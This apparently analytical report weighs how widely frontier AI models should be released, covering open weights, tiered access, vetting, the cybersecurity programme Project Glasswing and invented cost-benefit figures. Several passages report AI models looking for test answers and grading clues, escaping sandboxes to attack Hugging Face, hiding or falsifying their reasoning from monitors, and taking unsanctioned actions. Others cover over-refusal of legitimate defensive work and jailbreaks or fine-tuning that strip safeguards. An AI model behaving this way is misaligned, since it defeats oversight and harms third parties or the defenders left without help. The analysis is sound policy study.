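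The best reply is that adding suppliers may do little to check the powerful. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's safety limits. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). One company's refusal matters less when another can take the contract. Open weights may do little to check the powerful either, because a government or large company can run thousands of copies of a model while a citizens' group struggles to run one.

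### Fewer people who can find faults

Konwinski also argues that narrow access makes AI less safe. He writes that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. A developer's staff may share blind spots, and they have deadlines to meet.

The release of Fable 5 is some evidence for this. Anthropic had tested the underlying model extensively, but three days after the release, Amazon warned White House officials about a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to find such problems.

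In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments kept bomb designs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge official policy. With AI, fewer and fewer people outside the companies know how the most capable models are made, so lawmakers who want technical advice must turn largely to the companies they are supposed to regulate.

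People who favour narrow access can accept all this and still oppose releasing the weights, since a right to scrutinise a model need not include a right to download it. Lamerton's experiment supports them. Auditors who could only question the altered models had trouble detecting the hidden loyalty, but monitoring the training data revealed it. Most open-weight developers do not publish that data. An auditor with supervised access to the training data at a closed developer could therefore find a fault that thousands of people with downloaded weights would miss.

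Asawa and Gonzalez suggest giving trusted researchers secure access to models' internals. They object that companies now choose the researchers and the questions, and can end the access whenever they like. Supervised study addresses the concern about faults only if someone other than the developer has a say in those decisions.

### Defenders outside the chosen circle

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos only to a fixed group of critical infrastructure companies. A small hospital was unlikely to be in that group. The Stimson Center argues that restricting access leaves such defenders exposed and gains only a little time. The center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months.

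How people use those months then matters more than the restriction. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while it tightened control over models. If hospitals are no better protected when an open model catches up, the restriction will only have postponed the attacks.

Defenders can also lose a model they already have. On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users because it could not easily separate foreign users from the rest. The controls on Fable lasted until 30 June. A hospital that relied on either model for its defences would have lost access to it.

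A hospital can benefit from a model it never uses. If the makers of its records software use Mythos to find a flaw and then send out a fix, every customer is safer. Early access for a few software suppliers may protect more people than early access for thousands of hospitals without security staff, and it gives attackers less help. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for a first-of-its-kind model. It does not say how many attacks wider access to Mythos would have prevented, so the size of the harm from narrow access remains a guess. An estimate should at least separate defenders who need the model from those who need only its results.

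### Secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries about a later stage, when a company trains AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that companies would be tempted to hide it. In 2025 he guessed that a new frontier ability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected a longer delay for AGI because its makers would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. Meanwhile, they could use it to build stronger systems.

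During those months, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy. Some faults would lead an AI system to resist correction or hide the problem, and one such fault could be catastrophic if the system were more capable than its overseers. A small, hurried group with reasons to believe that all is well could easily miss one. If the system did work as intended, the same few people would hold unprecedented power.

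Kokotajlo used to think openness would speed up a dangerous race. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that foreign spies would learn what was kept from the public. For example, the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, while it was still hidden from the US Congress.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish the test scores of their best internal models and a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that a system is not endangering the public. Companies would also let employees criticise that argument openly and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. They would not have to release weights. He hopes this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the safety problem. He admits that the same small group would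 still make the decisions and that some bad actors would learn things sooner, and he is less confident in his remedies than in his diagnosis.

Critics can object that published scores show competitors which abilities are within reach and help them raise money to pursue those abilities. Foreign intelligence services may already know what is within reach, but a smaller AI company probably does not. How much this matters depends on whether competitors are already working as fast as they can.

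Existing rules leave room for secrecy. A US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing for up to 30 days before a developer gives a model to trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* points out that a company that never plans to share a model may fall outside that scheme. The institute, which broadly supports the Trump administration, estimated that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. It wants the government to learn of any model that beats a company's previous best, whether or not the company plans to release it.

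Other proposals also rely on disclosure. In October, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Three regulatory frameworks already require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS. Such reports could alert officials to warning signs without giving anyone outside the company access to the model, though officials would need enough expertise to recognise a bad report.

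### Dangerous use inside companies

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Amos Toh, Brennan Center for Justice, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Events that summer had already shown the need for this.

The best-known incident began with an OpenAI test of models' hacking skills. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how the models looked online for the answers instead of solving the problems, and then for clues about how the test would grade them. They were supposed to be in a sandbox, a computing environment with no route to the open internet. But the controls were too weak, nobody was watching, and the models had enough time and compute to keep trying, so they eventually got out and attacked Hugging Face's systems.

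The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. In September the two companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills' *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). That figure counts cases under investigation, so it doesn't show how many did damage. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Fortune (2026).

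Internal use can be riskier than public use of the same model. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, points out that internal models may run with weaker safeguards and with permission to change company code or execute commands. Internal models are also worth stealing, and according to IAPS's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, the industry's current security is probably insufficient against the most capable attackers, such as states. Someone who stole an unreleased model could have better hacking tools than anyone defending against them.

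Releasing a model would not have kept it in its sandbox, but tighter controls and someone watching it might have. Wider release would also have let many more people run the same model, perhaps with less care. These incidents are a strong reason to regulate how developers test and use their models. They count as a danger of narrow access only to the extent that outsiders with access would have noticed the weak controls first.

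### The case for few holders

Suppose each organisation that holds a model's weights has a 1% chance each year of having them stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 3% with three holders and about 26% with thirty. The later holders will probably also have smaller security budgets than the first three. A regulator can also station inspectors at three companies much more easily than at thirty.

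The race between developers is a second reason to keep the number small. MacCarthy and Beier compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down until they can control their models, but none does because a company that slows down alone may lose its position for good. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. OpenAI's founders added another competitor in 2015 because they did not trust Google to develop AI safely.

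An agreement to slow down is also harder to keep in a larger group. If each company has a 90% chance of honouring it, and one defection is enough to break it, the agreement holds 73% of the time among three companies and 35% of the time among ten. Anyone who hopes for a coordinated slowdown therefore has good reason to oppose spreading the ability to build frontier models.

This argument assumes that someone secures the few holders of advanced AI and makes them follow rules. Having few developers makes that supervision feasible but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported in 2026 that models had escaped their sandboxes during internal testing, according to Axios. If the existing companies are already racing as fast as they can, as Kokotajlo believes, another developer also adds less pressure than the argument suggests.

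### Staff who doubt their own models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released, according to people familiar with the internal debates. The models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

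The account supports restricting access because the people who know these models best doubt that the models are ready for the public. A closed model's safeguards do little if the model can get around them, and an open-weight release would be even worse.

It also supports outside supervision of internal use. If a developer cannot contain a model during a test, its staff take a risk each time they run it, and people outside the company share that risk without having agreed to it. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

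The two uses of the report are consistent, because one is about who else should get a model and the other is about who checks those who already have it. Nothing in the report suggests that public release would make these models easier to control. Its sources are unnamed, and readers cannot see the test results the sources describe or tell what share of employees agrees with them. The report is a good reason to demand an independent inspection, which would provide better evidence.

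### Comparing the two dangers

Someone deciding whether to widen access needs to set these harms against the added danger from attackers, which the marginal-risk formula estimates. The comparison comes down to a subtraction:

**net added harm = harm that wider access adds − harm from narrow access that it removes**

A negative result favours widening access. The work lies in filling in the two terms fairly.

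1. Describe the change exactly. Say which model it concerns, who would gain access, and whether they could use it, study it, modify it or build its equal.
2. Describe what will happen otherwise. Include how the developer's staff will use the model, and when other developers are likely to match it.
3. Go through the harms of narrow access and estimate how much of each this particular change would remove. A harm that would continue anyway counts as zero.
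4. Estimate what attackers and careless new holders would add. Count the harm that defenders prevent only once, since it could go on either side of the subtraction.
5. Look for a smaller change that removes most of the same harm, such as supervised study in place of open weights.
6. Ask which mistakes people could correct later. A developer can widen access next year but cannot recall published weights. A group that had used its lead to take lasting control could also prevent any later widening.

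Both sides of the debate over open weights tend to break the third rule. Supporters may credit open weights with preventing every abuse of power by AI companies, even though those companies would still have their chips and internal models. Those who favor restriction may treat a withheld model as harmless because the public cannot use it.

### One model, three decisions

Suppose a developer has an internal model that is better than any public one at breaking into computer systems. All the figures here are invented. Keeping the model internal causes expected harm each year in three ways:

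- There is a 2% chance that an undetected fault leads to an accident costing $10 billion, which is an expected $200 million.
- Hospitals and other defenders suffer $120 million of attacks that they could have stopped with the model.
- There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a small group uses the model to seize power. If that would do harm worth $1 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million.

The developer could first widen use by selling the model through a monitored service, while keeping the strongest hacking functions for vetted defenders. OpenAI planned something similar for its Astra model in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Suppose defenders then prevent $90 million of damage from the attacks, while criminals who get past the safeguards do $40 million of damage. The risks of an accident and a power grab stay the same.

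The developer could instead let several hundred vetted researchers study the model under supervision. Suppose they find enough faults to halve the chance of an accident, and leaks from the programme add $20 million of expected harm.

It could also widen the ability to build models, by publishing enough for five other groups to train equally capable ones. Suppose defenders now prevent all $120 million of the attacks, and the chance of a power grab halves because no group is far ahead. But each new builder has the same 2% chance of a $10 billion accident, so together the five add $1 billion a year in expected losses, not counting deliberate misuse.

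| Change | Harm removed | Harm added | Net added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider use | $90m | $40m | −$50m |
| Wider study | $100m | $20m | −$80m |
| Wider ability to build | $170m | $1,000m | +$830m |

On these figures the developer should sell the model with safeguards, let researchers in, and keep its training methods to itself.

The answer on building depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Davidson's 10% over 30 years, spread evenly, is about 0.35% a year, or 35 times the chance in the example. At that rate, halving the risk of a power grab removes about $1.75 billion of expected harm, and spreading the ability to build has a net benefit of about $870 million. But his estimate covers every way AI might help a group take power, so applying all of it to one model greatly overstates that model's share of the risk. Five new builders would add five more groups able to attempt a power grab.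 The answer also changes if each newcomer keeps its yearly accident risk below about 0.34%.

Whether to allow wider use depends mainly on the safeguards. If the model is like those Mills' sources describe, which their makers struggle to contain, $40 million is much too low an estimate of the harm wider use would add, and sales should wait. The case for outside study would then be stronger, because there would be more faults to find, but the researchers would have to work inside the developer's most secure facilities.

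## Choosing how a model is released

A developer that wants hospitals but not criminals to use its model has options between publishing the weights and keeping the model private. It can offer access to a few partners, to anyone who passes a check, or to every paying customer, with filters in place. The choice also determines how much the developer can see, change or take back later.

OpenAI made gradual release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote text. The company feared that people would use the model for fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version with about 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI time to watch for harm, but it could not have recalled any version that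 people had already downloaded.

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, in which people can use a model only through an interface that the developer controls. In Toh and Jain's summary, this lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and cut people off. In 2023 Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with the developer losing control as release becomes more open. Others have since proposed ways to decide where on that gradient different models belong.

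### Seven forms of release

| Form | Access for outsiders | What the developer can observe | What it can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | None | All use, if it keeps records | Everything |
| Named partners | Use; some study | Requests from known organisations | The model, or one partner's access |
| Trusted access | Use with fewer safeguards; study by asking questions | Requests from people it has identified | The model, or one user's access |
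| Public service with safeguards | Use; study by asking questions | Requests, often without knowing who is behind them | The model, its filters or any account |
| Service with customer training | The same, plus limited modification | Requests and training examples | The same, plus customers' versions |
| Open weights | Use, study and modification | Download counts and whatever users publish | Nothing in copies people already have |
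| Full open source | All four kinds, given enough compute | The same as for open weights | Nothing in copies people already have |

Internal use gives the developer the most control, but only if the developer monitors its models closely. The 2026 escapes from test sandboxes happened during internal use.

A developer can release a model only to named partners, which it picks and signs agreements with, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing. This leaves out other defenders, and it achieves little if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unique, because the security company Aisle had reproduced many of its published feats with smaller, cheaper public models.

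Trusted access replaces the developer's list with an application process. The developer can admit thousands of users this way and remove one without affecting the others. Vetting fails when the developer admits someone who misuses the model or rejects someone who needs it.

A public service relies on filters, which are usually separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It built Fable 5's filters to block the first two. The filters also block much of the third group and some benign requests, because Anthropic sets a "safety margin" to catch dangerous requests that look almost harmless. The company can change what the filters block after release. In August 2026 it changed the biology filters so that they sent about 85% fewer requests to an older model, according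 to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Attackers try to bypass these filters with jailbreaks or use stolen account keys. For honest customers, the problem is that the developer can change the product while they rely on it. Users of Anthropic's coding tool complained in early 2026 that unannounced changes had made it worse (Fortune, 2026).

Customers can train a model through the developer's service by uploading examples. The developer's computers then adjust a copy of the model, which the customers use without holding its weights. Such training can weaken safeguards. In one experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers removed GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's training service. A provider can at least look for training that weakens safeguards and delete the altered copy.

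Open weights come with a licence, but the developer can seldom enforce it. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited military use. But honest users benefit from the developer's loss of control. A hospital that runs its own copy knows that nobody will suddenly alter the model or switch it off.

Full open source has the same weaknesses as open weights. It also includes the code and training data, which helps less careful groups build their own models. Publishing the data can expose private or copyrighted material, which is one reason so few releases are fully open source.

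### Two proposals for sorting models into tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose a sequence of access levels for AI models. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox without having the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these levels. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests for deciding how open a model can be.

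Restricted downloads are the weakest step. Meta tried them in February 2023 with its first LLaMA model, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. If 500 researchers each hold a copy, and each copy has a 0.2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%. One leak turns a restricted release into an open one. A sandbox avoids this problem, but somebody has to pay to run it.

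It is also hard to say which models have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because of weapons risks, yet in July 2025 DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured general ability, and Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic had not disclosed the specific tests and thresholds behind its judgment. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the two models belonged in the same tier.

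The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model, which Toh and Jain published in September 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | Models | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Deliberately limited in ability | Anyone, anonymously, with open weights |
| 2. Exploration | Substantial ability, below frontier thresholds | Researchers and businesses, with more checks as ability rises |
| 3. Frontier | At or near the frontier | Vetted organisations, through a recorded service; no public weights |

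Independent bodies would assign the tiers by looking at four things: what the model can do, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest result decides:

**tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)**

This rule stops a developer from calling a dangerous model "educational" to get it into Tier 1, but it can also put harmless systems in Tier 3. Suppose a hospital uses a small model that manages appointments for days at a time, with authority to change bookings. That is level 3 on the proposal's 0-to-4 autonomy scale, and levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 whatever its ability. The appointment system could end up under the same rules as a model that can attack a power grid.

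Autonomy also depends on the software around a model, so it is a better measure for finished products than for models. Weights can't take actions until someone connects them to tools. With an open-weight model, that happens after release, when the tier no longer restricts anyone.

The boundary of Tier 3 has a larger effect. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are frontier models that ordinary subscribers already use with safeguards. Read strictly, the proposal would reserve both for vetted organisations. It also leaves open what happens as models age. If "frontier" means close to the current best, a model that can help attackers will drop into Tier 2 once better ones appear, even though it is just as dangerous. If the thresholds stay fixed, more and more ordinary models will move into Tier 3. A threshold for each dangerous ability, fixed until a regulator revises it to reflect better defences,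 would handle this better than a single ranking.

Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights leak, that some developers will publish anyway, and that limiting frontier access concentrates power. They expect tiers to slow the spread of frontier models and make it more expensive, but not to stop it.

### How vetting works

Developers vet people because the purpose of a request is often unclear from the request itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a programmer might ask a model to find flaws in code in order to fix them, while an attacker might ask the same thing to exploit them.

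OpenAI began that programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for general defence, and its Red tier is for people who test systems by attacking them with permission. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has similar tiers called Defense Access and Red Team Access. A third, Specialized Access, covers tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks. A hospital security team that wanted help with analysing malware would go through roughly these steps:

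1. It applies as an organisation. Individuals can normally apply only for the lowest tier at either company.
2. It proves its identity. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and for a government photo ID from the person applying, who may also have to take a live selfie. OpenAI's checks on individuals also include a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
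3. It secures its accounts, so that a criminal can't simply steal a vetted login. Anthropic requires a second sign-in factor and new API keys at least every seven days, with stricter rules from 15 December 2026. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key.
4. It describes its work. The higher tiers also require proof. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.
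5. It waits. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has made the second slower. It reviews Specialized Access with the US government and sets no deadline.
6. An administrator switches the access on for the right staff. Anthropic allows up to 75 people on Red Team Access and 25 on Specialized Access.
7. The team accepts monitoring. Anthropic normally has to retain its data, and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations.

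The access tiers differ in ways their names don't show. Blue users get fewer refusals from some OpenAI models, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless the user has Red access. An independent researcher therefore can't normally use the company's strongest public model with fewer refusals. Anthropic, by contrast, includes Mythos 5.2 in Defense Access, which individuals can get.

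The rules leave out some honest defenders. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. Its support staff can neither overturn a failed identity check nor explain it. The company once removed access from a group of users because of its own verification error and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company said that OpenAI rejected them after they passed the identity check, although Anthropic had approved them at once. This is one person's account.

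Small hospitals may have the most trouble getting access, because many rely on outside firms for security and have no team of their own to vet. Anthropic's approval covers only a firm's own systems, so the firm needs a second approval before its staff can use the model for clients. Even then, the clients cannot send requests to the model themselves.

An identity check can't show what someone will do with a model, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks will not prevent all misuse. A test in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much depends on them. The company gave its models advanced requests, such as for ways to bypass a login or combine several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the outside filters but leaves the refusals the model learned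 in training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Red users, completed 95.0%.

One of those requests was for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A thief would want the same tool, so with Red users, nearly all the protection comes from vetting them and monitoring them afterward.

### The cost of wrongly blocked work

When OpenAI's escaped test models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried leading closed models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the logs inside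 the company.

Open Source For You (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among the models that refused. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign work, so a refusal from Fable 5 would have been a mistake by Anthropic's own standard. OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access only after the breach.

Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further and told Fortune (2026) that relying on closed models during an attack is dangerous. His company's business is hosting open models, but the incident supports his point. The advice is less helpful to a small hospital, which may not be able to run GLM-5.2. Such a hospital needs vetting that it or its security firm can complete before an attack.

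Filters block so much legitimate work partly because attackers are rare. Suppose that one cybersecurity request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a filter catches 95% of those requests but also blocks 5% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it stops 95 from attackers and about 50,000 from everyone else, or more than 500 legitimate requests for each malicious one. The ratio would be even worse among vetted users, because fewer of them are attackers, and that is a good reason to relax the filters for them.

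*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured the problem with 2,390 real examples from a US college competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused requests that contained words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack, and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused more often when users said they had permission. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Promptfoo, so the rates are out of date. But defenders were still reporting high refusal rates in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

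### Protections meant to survive open release

For an open-weight model, any lasting protection has to be in the weights. The main candidate is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text relevant to biological threats. To simulate an attack, they then retrained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of that kind of text, across 10,000 training steps.

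The filtered models resisted this retraining well, while earlier protections added after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering did no measurable damage to unrelated abilities. However, an attacker could get around much of the protection by putting the right documents in the prompt.

The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model may work out some of what the filter removed. The tests measured knowledge rather than success in a laboratory. Filtering probably has to be thorough, since OpenAI's partial filtering for gpt-oss made no clear difference.

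Özcan and colleagues describe three other methods. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards hard to remove. Deep-Lock encrypts the weights so that only someone with a key can modify them, although a user with the key could share it. Unlearning is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but retraining may bring it back. All three are at an early stage, and a developer should not rely on any of them for a model that would be dangerous if they failed.

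### Choosing a form for one model

Suppose a developer has a new model that is good at office and medical work and also at finding software flaws. Tests suggest that wide release would be safe, but the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests missed something serious. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. The last column covers the first year and subtracts 10% of the extra harm for as long as that harm would last.

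| Form of release | Benefit per month | Harm per month if the tests are right | Extra harm per month if they are wrong | Months until the developer can stop the extra harm | Net benefit in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named partners | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 36 |
| Trusted access only | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 95 |
| Public service with safeguards | 30 | 5 | 60 | 2 | 288 |
| Public service plus trusted access | 38 | 6 | 70 | 2 | 370 |
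| Open weights | 50 | 15 | 200 | 12 or more | 180 |

If the tests were certain to be right, open weights would be best, with a net benefit of $420 million against $384 million for the public service plus trusted access. With a 10% chance of error, the public service plus trusted access is much better, because the developer could tighten its filters after two months. Open weights are better only if the chance of error is below about 1.6%. A strict reading of Toh and Jain's tiers would put this model in Tier 3 if its hacking ability is near the frontier, and allow only trusted access. On these figures, that would give up $275 million of net benefit.

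If filtering the training data cut the extra harm from open weights to $40 million a month without making the model less useful, open release would be slightly better even with the 10% chance of error. Filtering is more likely to work this well for a danger like biological weapons, which depends on specialised knowledge. The ability to find software flaws comes largely from general programming skill, which a developer could hardly remove and still have a model worth publishing.

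## Choosing when to release a model and who gets it first

An attacker can use a software flaw within hours of finding it, while defenders may need months to fix it everywhere. If both get a flaw-finding model on the same day, attackers have the advantage at first. This is the argument for delaying public release and giving the model first to people who repair systems.

### How a head start works

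Suppose a new model can find flaws in the records software that hundreds of hospitals use. A staged release would go through five steps:

1. The software's makers run the model on their own code, and people check that each reported flaw is real.
2. Anyone who finds a flaw in someone else's code tells its maintainers privately. By custom, the finder publishes the details after 90 days or, if a fix comes out within that time, about 45 days after the fix.
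3. The maintainers write, test and release a fix.
4. Each hospital installs it.
5. The developer opens the model to more users.

A developer that widens access to a model as soon as security fixes exist leaves the hospitals that are slowest to install them exposed. The Firefox experiment by Epoch AI showed that a published fix can be turned into an attack before users have the update.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this head start an adaptation buffer. It is the limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't do it yet. It can begin before the model exists, if tests give clear warning that the ability is coming.

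Toner argued against plans to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but reproducing any fixed ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. A government that wanted to block that ability permanently would have to monitor ever more people using ever smaller machines. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who develops and gets AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that society also needs to adapt.

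Toner supports short delays and better forecasts because both lengthen the buffer. For biology, she suggests using the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control.

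### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners that would use it for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed to provide up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

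Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Maintainers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

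Repairs were much slower in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and keeps a public count of what it has reported to their maintainers. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) published the November ones.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
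| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check may be false alarms, and Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. But a fix doesn't protect a hospital until the hospital installs it, and the count doesn't cover installation.

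A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, so most of the delay came from waiting for someone to start. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. AI can help with the repairs too. The Linux Foundation, a Glasswing partner, reports in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman was sceptical at first but came to find some AI-written fixes "pretty good".

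Companies that repaired their own code moved much faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier, but that is over three times the number of open-source fixes in Anthropic's November count. Much useful defensive work did not require the withheld model.

### What outsiders made of it

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most on building working attacks, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed flaws after Mythos appeared. But according to a summary of Epoch AI's analysis on jc-aiwiki, spending on the search surged at the same time, so part of the spike may come from more searching rather than a better model.

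Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding, but outsiders can use it to check that the company has not changed the record only after the period of secrecy ends.

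The security firm VulnCheck found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude called 91.5% serious and maintainers called 51.3% serious. In Anthropic's sample of 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious, reviewers agreed with the rating for 62.4%. Counts based on the model's ratings are therefore too high, though even half that many serious flaws would be a large number.

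OpenAI instead put GPT-5.5 on general sale on 23 April, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, although both models had shown large gains in the UK institute's hacking tests. Its programme for vetted defenders, now called Daybreak, had been taking applications since February. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, Epoch AI rated Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks, so Anthropic had more reason to wait.

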